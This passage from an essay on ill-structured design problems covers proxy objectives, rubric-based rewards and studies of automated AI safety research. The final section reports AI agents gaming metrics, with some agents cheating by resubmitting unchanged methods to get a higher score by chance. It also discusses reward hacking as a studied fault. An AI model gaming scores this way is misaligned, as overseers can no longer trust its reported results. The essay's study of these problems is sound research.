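In 1973, the year of Simon's paper, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber described "wicked" problems in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They were writing about public policy problems such as reducing poverty or routing a freeway. They argued that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because what planners need to know about it depends on the solutions they are considering. For example, planners will study schools if they suspect that people are poor because they lack skills, and clinics if they suspect bad health. A wicked problem also has no stopping rule to show when the work is finished, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. The people affected judge the outcome by different values, and nobody is entitled to decide which judgment is correct.

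Simon could answer the point about formulation. His retrieval mechanism replaces goals and constraints throughout the work, so the solver only needs a formulation that will do for the next small problem, not a definitive one. He would also have accepted stopping when patience runs out, since he had coined the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough. But someone has to judge what is good enough, and Simon offers little on who that should be. The navy's design went to a Board for final approval, but commuters and the people whose homes stand in the way of a freeway may not accept any board's view of what the road is worth.

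Dorst (2006), in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, found a similar difficulty even with one designer and one client. Designers base each step on their interpretation of the earlier ones, so two designers with the same brief can end up solving different problems. Dorst concluded that there may be no single, knowable problem at the start. In an earlier study with Nigel Cross, he had found that designers develop the problem and the solution together until the two fit. Dorst also accused Simon of assuming what he needed to show when he claimed that an ill-structured problem "soon converts itself" into a well-structured one. He pointed out that the two kinds of problem can differ even if the boundary between them is blurred.

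The remark about boundaries is correct, but Simon's argument also relied on mechanisms that might work on both sides of the blurred boundary. He could also accept much of what Dorst wrote about interpretation, because his own criteria for structure depend on the solver, and he thought a solver's preconceptions make the world look better structured than it is. But he could not say which of two architects had worked on the client's problem.

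Dorst's alternative includes a way to judge solutions. He treated a design problem as a conflict between requirements that are each valid but cannot all be met as stated. For example, a product that cannot be moved may have to be available when people need it and take up no space when they don't. A proposal counts as a solution only if it is acceptable from every relevant standpoint, which in practice usually means to every stakeholder. Rittel and Webber would presumably have objected that some stakeholders never agree.

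### What an omitted criterion costs

Suppose there is only one client, who knows what she likes but forgets to mention part of it. The following example is constructed, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A builder has twelve units of budget to divide among space, warmth and quiet, and the value of the house to the client is

value = √space + √warmth + √quiet

The square roots make each extra unit of space, warmth or quiet worth less than the one before. The best house has 4 units of each, for a value of 6. But the client tells an AI system to maximise √space + √warmth and leaves out quiet. That sum is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what she wants. Starting from the best house, the system takes units from quiet and splits them equally between space and warmth.

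| Space | Warmth | Quiet | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.24 | 5.97 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The proxy score rises from 4 to 4.90 while the true value to the client falls from 6 to 4.90. Losing the first unit of quiet lowers the true value by about 0.03 and losing the last lowers it by 0.79, so an early inspection would hardly show anything wrong.

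The same proxy can help for a while. If the house starts with 1 unit of space, 1 of warmth and 10 of quiet, its value is 5.16. As the system moves units out of quiet, the value rises to 6 and then falls to 4.90, below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can include only J of them, fewer than L, in the machine's objective. More of any attribute is always better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the machine maximizes the objective it was given. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, as happened with quiet in the earlier example.

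The harm from omitting an attribute depends on how low that attribute can fall. In the example, quiet cannot fall below zero, so forgetting it reduces the value to the client by at most 1.10 compared with the best house. The main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It shows that, for any level of value u, however low, maximising the proxy will eventually bring the value of the world below u if at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

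The theorem also requires a condition called compactness. Here this means that, for every value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is closed and bounded. Loosely, any state far enough away in any direction is either impossible or bad. Without this condition the guarantee fails, because a machine can maximise some proxies while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. In the example, that means holding quiet at 4, but somebody has to know that quiet needs protecting. The second is for the person to keep updating the proxy so that it always includes the attributes where a small increase would do the most good. In the house that starts with 10 units of quiet, those are space and warmth, and the client should stop the machine when all three attributes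 reach 4. This second remedy works if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

Changing the proxy during the work closely resembles what Simon's architect does when he remembers a new requirement, though this comparison is an interpretation and has limits. The model reads as a warning, but it is rather optimistic for people like Simon's architect and Reitman's composer, because it assumes that the person knows everything she cares about and only has trouble conveying it to the machine. The architect may never have thought of quiet, and the composer could not have listed his requirements for a counter-melody before he had a theme.

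A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding more than the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy gives a large reward for reaching the goal and a small one for reaching an intermediate state. After reaching the goal, the machine must go a very long time without reward, so it earns a higher average reward by staying in the intermediate state permanently.

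### Checkable answers and written rubrics

AI developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Such a program is a test of the kind McCarthy described, except that developers also need it to finish quickly.

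Plenty of questions have no such check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrote a separate list of criteria, or rubric, for each question, and used another language model as the judge. In one version, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

r = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

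With a single criterion, "matches the known answer", this becomes the checkable reward again.

One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting everything at once is risky, so the reference answer is about 150. The rubric has seven items. Two are essential (using the formula and recommending 150), three are important, one is optional, and one is a pitfall (failing to mention the danger of overcorrection). In training, essential items had a weight of 1, important items 0.7, optional items 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, so the seven weights add up to 5.3.

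An answer could apply the formula and use the patient's data correctly but recommend all 780. It would meet one essential and one important item, so it would score 1.7/5.3, or about 0.32. That seems too high for five times the recommended dose. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle, and they got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating.

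The rubrics helped. The researchers trained a small model and tested it on medical conversations, using criteria that doctors had written. The model scored 23.9% when trained on the judge's unaided ratings, 32.0% with rubrics written by a language model, and 35.9% when that language model could see a reference answer first. Rubrics by human experts did about as well, at 34.8%. Using the same generic list for every question, with items such as "response is concise", worked less well because it left out what particular questions required.

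Including pitfalls in the rubrics made no difference, and the score was 37.2% with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing a useful pitfall requires anticipating the model's mistakes, which is difficult for a language model. Requirements that never occur to Simon's architect present the same difficulty, since nobody can put a requirement in a rubric without thinking of it first.

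In Simon's terms, a rubric lists at the start the considerations an architect would have recalled while designing. The reference answer makes this possible in medicine, where good answers to a question tend to be similar. A rubric would work less well for a fugue, because the judge would need criteria that depend on choices the model has just made, which a list written beforehand can describe only vaguely.

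Rubrics are also useful where a definite check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that checking only the final answer reveals nothing about the reasoning behind it. It describes work in which combining checkable rewards with rubrics did better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad steps in mathematical arguments that still reach the correct answer. So even in mathematics, a test of the answer may leave out something people want.

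### Automating safety research

AI safety research contains both kinds of problem. Two studies from August 2026, both with authors at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested AI systems on such problems. One study used problems with numerical scores, and the other used problems where expert opinion was the only standard.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude agents work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth). The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They reduced all ten faults. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The share was lowest for sycophancy and highest for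 reward hacking, which means exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants.

The researchers designed the proxy carefully. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the progress on each, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero. The forgetful client's house, which had no quiet at all, would also score zero on such a measure if quiet were on her list. The researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and they kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. The improvements carried over to the hidden benchmark, but the results did not generalise when agents worked on only one benchmark.

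The agents also beat 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It still shows how much a solver gains from a test it can use repeatedly.

But people had chosen the ten faults and the benchmarks. If a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. Even an existing metric may fail to measure what people want. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of three case studies from Arcadia Impact, reports that metrics often strayed from the spirit of the task, and that models told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted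 an unchanged method hoping to get a higher score by chance.

Where no good metric exists, somebody has to judge the research itself. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage anything. Human reviewers might miss the errors.

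In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could take over some of this judging. Ten safety researchers rated research proposals that Claude had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The models then predicted which of two proposals an expert had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random guessing.

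The 77% figure overstates how much the experts agreed. Before discussion they agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement reached 68% once Baig and colleagues kept only the ratings that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion. The final set also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. These filters made the problem better structured by removing the cases where experts had no clear preference. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves out many of the choices that research managers face.

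Giving the models written criteria did not solve their difficulties either. The researchers instructed them not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models did so anyway. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

Fable 5's result was only just better than guessing would explain, and the other leading models tested did not clearly beat chance. This kind of judgment therefore does not seem to come with general ability. But 92 pairs is a small sample, and a model may have defensible preferences that differ from those of ten particular people. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 also had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

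More time would help with some of the experts' disagreements. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which experiments might settle. But in 21% the researchers disagreed about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty, which neither rereading the proposal nor running the experiment would resolve.
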